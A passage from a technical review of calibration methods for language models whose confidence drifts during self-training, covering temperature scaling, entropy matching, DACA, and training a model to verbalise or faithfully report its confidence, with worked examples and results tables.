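If training has doubled all of a model's logits, dividing them by a temperature of 2 restores the original probabilities exactly. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, for a single choice among fixed options, entropy rises with temperature. They also show that, of all distributions with a given entropy, the rescaled one is closest to the original in KL divergence. Temperature scaling therefore adjusts the model's confidence while changing its preferences as little as possible.

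However, intrinsic rewards don't generally multiply the logits. A full majority-vote update adds the same amount to the log-odds of every majority answer. Suppose a calibrated model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.60 on one group of two-option questions and 0.90 on another. After three full updates with $\beta = 1$, these probabilities become 0.97 and 0.99. A temperature of about 3.9 returns average confidence to 0.75 but leaves the groups at 0.71 and 0.79, so the model is 11 points overconfident on the first group and 11 points underconfident on the second. Subtracting 3 from the log-odds would restore both original probabilities, but the developer would have to know that training had added 3.

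A single temperature generally can't repair a loss of discrimination. With two options, dividing all the log-odds by the same number keeps the questions in the same order of confidence. With more options, the order can change a little, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out. For example, a temperature of 2 lowers the top option on one question from 0.70 to 0.60 if a single other option has the remaining 0.30. It lowers the top option on another question from 0.79 to 0.58 if two other options have 0.105 each, which reverses the order. Such changes depend on how the model spreads its remaining probability, and they need not favour correct answers. *CalArena* (2026) makes the more general point that rescaling can reduce the part of a Brier score that comes from miscalibration, but not the part that comes from failing to separate right answers from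 wrong ones.

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) measured both effects on 23,391 answers to mathematics problems. Stated confidence averaged 0.790, but only 51.8% of the answers were right. A temperature of 4.35, fitted with correct answers, cut ECE from 0.278 to 0.142 and left AUROC at 0.72. Mean confidence was still 0.580, partly because temperature can only pull a stated probability of being right towards 0.5. If a model states 0.8 for answers that are right 30% of the time, no temperature will bring the stated 0.8 below 0.5. A more flexible curve, also fitted with correct answers, lowered mean confidence to 0.518, but AUROC stayed at 0.72.

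### Restoring the starting entropy

A temperature fitted before training can go out of date as the model changes. Sumit and colleagues used a method called entropy matching to update it without new labels. They tested the method on their five-round loop, in which Qwen3-1.7B imitates its own answers.

They first used the correct answers to their multiple-choice questions to fit a temperature of about 10.5 to the starting model. At that temperature, they computed the mean entropy of the model's probabilities over the answer options. After each round, they ran the new model on the questions and, without using the correct answers, chose the temperature that returned mean entropy to its starting value.

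In the earlier two-option example, training raises the log-odds from 10.5 to 12.6. At the old temperature of 10.5, this raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.77 and lowers the entropy from 0.58 to 0.54 nats. Entropy matching raises the temperature to 12.6, which restores the original probability and entropy.

In every version of the loop except one, entropy matching gave an ECE within 0.010 of that from refitting the temperature with correct answers. The exception was label smoothing, which trains the model to spread some probability over all tokens. Its ECE was 0.102 with entropy matching and 0.081 after refitting with correct answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that smoothing changes the shape of the distribution as well as its temperature. Entropy matching also worked on Qwen3-8B trained on the dataset's reference answers, where ECE was 0.247 at the original temperature, 0.057 with entropy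 matching and 0.059 after refitting with correct answers.

These results provide only limited evidence about correcting overconfidence. In the standard loop, where confidence had drifted up by about five points, ECE was 0.090 with or without entropy matching, because chance errors in the bins hid the drift. For the smaller model, the largest corrections were to versions that had become underconfident. No experiment tested the method on the kind of large rise in confidence that intrinsic rewards cause.

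Entropy matching also assumes that accuracy stays the same. In these runs it stayed between 55% and 58%, but intrinsic rewards can change it much more. Suppose a calibrated model starts with 60% accuracy and 60% confidence. If training raises accuracy to 80%, restoring the old entropy leaves the model about 20 points underconfident. If training collapses and accuracy falls to 5%, the same procedure leaves it about 55 points overconfident, and the problem can't be detected from the entropy.

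The first calibration still needs labels. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) warns that a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly to others, so a developer might need labelled questions for each subject. Sumit and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models and measured confidence only from the option letters in multiple-choice questions.

Applying the method to written answers is harder because models apply temperature one token at a time. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which the model slightly prefers a first token after which the second is almost evenly split. After the other first token, the second is nearly certain. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.33 makes the model choose that other token more often, and the entropy of the whole text falls from about 1.08 to 1.06 nats. More than one temperature can therefore give the same entropy.

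### Changes to the self-training loop

Sumit and colleagues also changed the training itself. The table shows the results after five rounds, averaged over three runs. Drift is mean confidence minus accuracy, measured at the temperature fitted at the start.

| Training | Drift | AUROC | Average precision | ECE, old temperature | ECE, entropy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.741 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
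| One pass over each answer | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.781 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.752 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Skip tokens already above 0.9 | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.767 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.811 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.798 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.784 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

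Training for a single pass, adding an entropy bonus and skipping confident tokens all kept the model close to calibrated, but none raised AUROC by more than chance could explain. The single pass preserved average precision, which had started at 0.782, so the model's most confident answers stayed about as reliable as before.

Focal loss and training on two samples per question improved discrimination but made the model underconfident. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss on a token with probability $p$ by $(1-p)^\gamma$, so tokens the model already expects add little to the total. This lowers confidence even when the model minimizes the loss exactly. If one of two options is right 80% of the time, the usual loss is lowest when the model gives that option a probability of 0.80, but focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at about 0.63.

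Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers, which requires ground truth, caused the largest overshoot and left the model underconfident by 19 points. In the single run described earlier, training only on the more confident half of the model's answers left it overconfident. Earlier theoretical work showed that a similar filter can prevent collapse, so a method that protects accuracy may still make calibration worse.

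Entropy matching can correct the overshoot from focal loss. Using both gave an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.750, compared with an AUROC of 0.699 for the standard loop with entropy matching. The improvement in ranking may come partly from weaker training, because training on half the data also raised AUROC, to 0.721. Three runs were too few to separate the two effects.

These remedies may work less well with an intrinsic reward. Training on each sample only once helps in the standard loop because repetition causes most of the sharpening there, but a majority-vote reward pushes probability towards the winning answer even in a single pass.

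### Using the pretrained model as a reference

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids labels even for the first calibration. Its method, DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), relies on pretrained models often being well calibrated when they answer directly. The tuned model and its pretrained version answer the same unlabelled questions. DACA keeps the questions on which both choose the same option, then finds the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's.

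Questions on which the pretrained and tuned models disagree would distort the result. Suppose the pretrained model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, but the tuned model gives B the higher probability. No finite temperature can lower the tuned model's probability for B to 0.5, let alone 0.4, so this question pushes the temperature up without limit. With many such questions, the tuned model ends up underconfident. Luo and colleagues state that the temperature rises without limit for any number of options, but with three or more this also depends on how the remaining probability is spread.

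On MMLU, DACA cut the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly below the 9.7% that temperature scaling reached with a small labelled set. The reference model can come from a different model family. With the pretrained Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

Luo and colleagues also tested DACA on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through labelled reinforcement learning, and its ECE fell from 25.2% to 6.0%. However, the model's ECE was already 25.1% before the reinforcement learning, after training on preference comparisons. The result shows that DACA can correct such a model, but not that it can undo drift from reinforcement learning.

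Pretrained models tend to be underconfident on mathematics when they reason before answering, so DACA would transfer that error by copying their confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that base-model confidence performed poorly on five Qwen3 reasoning models compared with agreement among the tuned model's own samples. But agreement is a risky substitute after training with intrinsic rewards, because majority-vote rewards push it towards 1 whether or not the answer is right. *BaseCal* (2026) keeps the base model as the reference but uses hidden states instead of only adjusting probabilities.

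### Calibrating before, during or after self-improvement

When a model revises its answers over several rounds, the timing of calibration also matters. Huang and colleagues compared calibrating once before the revisions with calibrating once after them and calibrating in every round. They used a small network to estimate a suitable temperature for each task, and tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and the distilled Llama model on MMLU.

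Their abstract recommends calibrating in every round, but the introduction reports the lowest ECE from calibrating once at the end. The results and conclusion support calibrating at the end. The other two orders left ECE relatively high, and for Llama-2 well above its level without calibration.

Calibrating first probably fails because later revisions change the model's confidence again. That doesn't explain the result for calibrating in every round, because that method also ends with a calibration step. In that case, Huang and colleagues suggest that alternating the two processes dilutes the correction. The result doesn't conflict with entropy matching, because Sumit and colleagues rescaled only the test probabilities and never fed them back into training.

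Calibrating first had one advantage, in that the distilled model's accuracy rose steadily, without the early dip it showed under revision alone. Temperature scaling doesn't change the most probable option, so the gain must have come through the later revisions. With only two models, the difference could also be chance.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Rescaling probabilities doesn't help a person who sees only the confidence a model states. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to state its confidence more informatively. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli then trained it to state a confidence ranging from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all were. Counting right answers requires ground truth, although Cacioli calls the method self-consistency.

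The planned experiment failed. Cacioli trained only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Nearly all the confidence targets were therefore close to 95%, and the model learned to state high confidence almost every time. On new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the targets shuffled between questions stayed at chance, so the model had learned something about which answers were right. But it stated almost only two confidence values, 95% and 5%. Answers given 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those given 5% were right 22.3%. The overconfidence at 95% and the underconfidence at 5% cancelled in the average, so mean confidence nearly equalled accuracy even though ECE was about 0.18.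 A temperature of about 2.4 would correct both values, but accuracy was still 7.5 points below where it started.

The failed experiment suggests that using agreement as the target after training with majority votes could also fail. The samples would agree on nearly every question, so nearly every target would again be high. The follow-up worked because it had low targets, which came mainly from 729 questions that the model got wrong all ten times. Without ground truth, any of those questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer would have received a high target.

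Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before each model answered, they read its prediction from a probe, a small function applied to the model's hidden states. The correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73 on held-out topics, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. Even with ground truth, though, training may not teach a model to recognise its confident mistakes.

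The trained confidence followed accuracy closely only on questions similar to the training data. On other subjects, it followed output consistency, meaning how strongly the model concentrated its probability on one option. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on held-out medical topics correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often highly confident when it consistently chose the same wrong option.

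Yax and colleagues found that models learned early in training to track consistency, and could do so on any subject. The models learned to track accuracy later, and only within particular subjects. The study didn't test models trained with intrinsic rewards. But if such training has already concentrated a model's probabilities on fewer answers, confidence that relies on consistency will probably be too high as well.

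### Faithful reports of inflated confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim for what they call faithful calibration. A model is faithful if its stated confidence matches how much its sampled answers agree, whether or not the answer is right.

In their method, RLMF, the model states a confidence for each sentence it writes. The sentence counts as faithful if that number is close to the agreement among samples. The model also predicts what share of its sentences is faithful. If the true share is $F$ and the prediction is $\hat F$, the accuracy of the prediction is

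$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

For responses with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by $1 + Z$. If three of four sentences are faithful, a prediction of 0.75 doubles that part, while 0.25 multiplies it by 1.75. RLMF does use ground truth, because the reward also has terms for accuracy and for the match between confidence and correctness.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten datasets. Faithfulness in the table runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score compares agreement among samples with correctness. "Plain" training uses the same rewards without the multiplier.

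| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Plain | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Plain | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

RLMF made both models much more faithful. But plain training gave Llama a better Brier score, so the RLMF version's underlying confidence predicted correctness less well.

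A faithful report of a model's confidence is useful only if that confidence is well calibrated. The calibrated model that gives the more likely of two answers a probability of 0.6 would faithfully report 60% before full sharpening and 100% afterwards, although that answer is right 60% of the time in both cases. After sharpening, its reports would be perfectly faithful but overconfident by 40 percentage points. If the sharpened model stated 60% every time, it would be well calibrated, even though the reports would no longer match its internal confidence.

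*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, but acknowledges that calibration is a special case. A model can compare its statements with its own behaviour, but it needs an outside source to know how often its answers are right.

A frozen copy of the starting model can still show how confident the model was before training inflated its confidence. In the example of the little-known architect, the starting model gives its most common year in 12% of samples, and the sharpened model gives the same year in 95%. A developer could therefore report 12% as the confidence in that year, but this would be reliable only if the starting model was well calibrated on such questions. When the two models choose different years, the starting model's confidence applies to a different answer from the sharpened model's, which is why DACA leaves out questions on which the models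 disagree.
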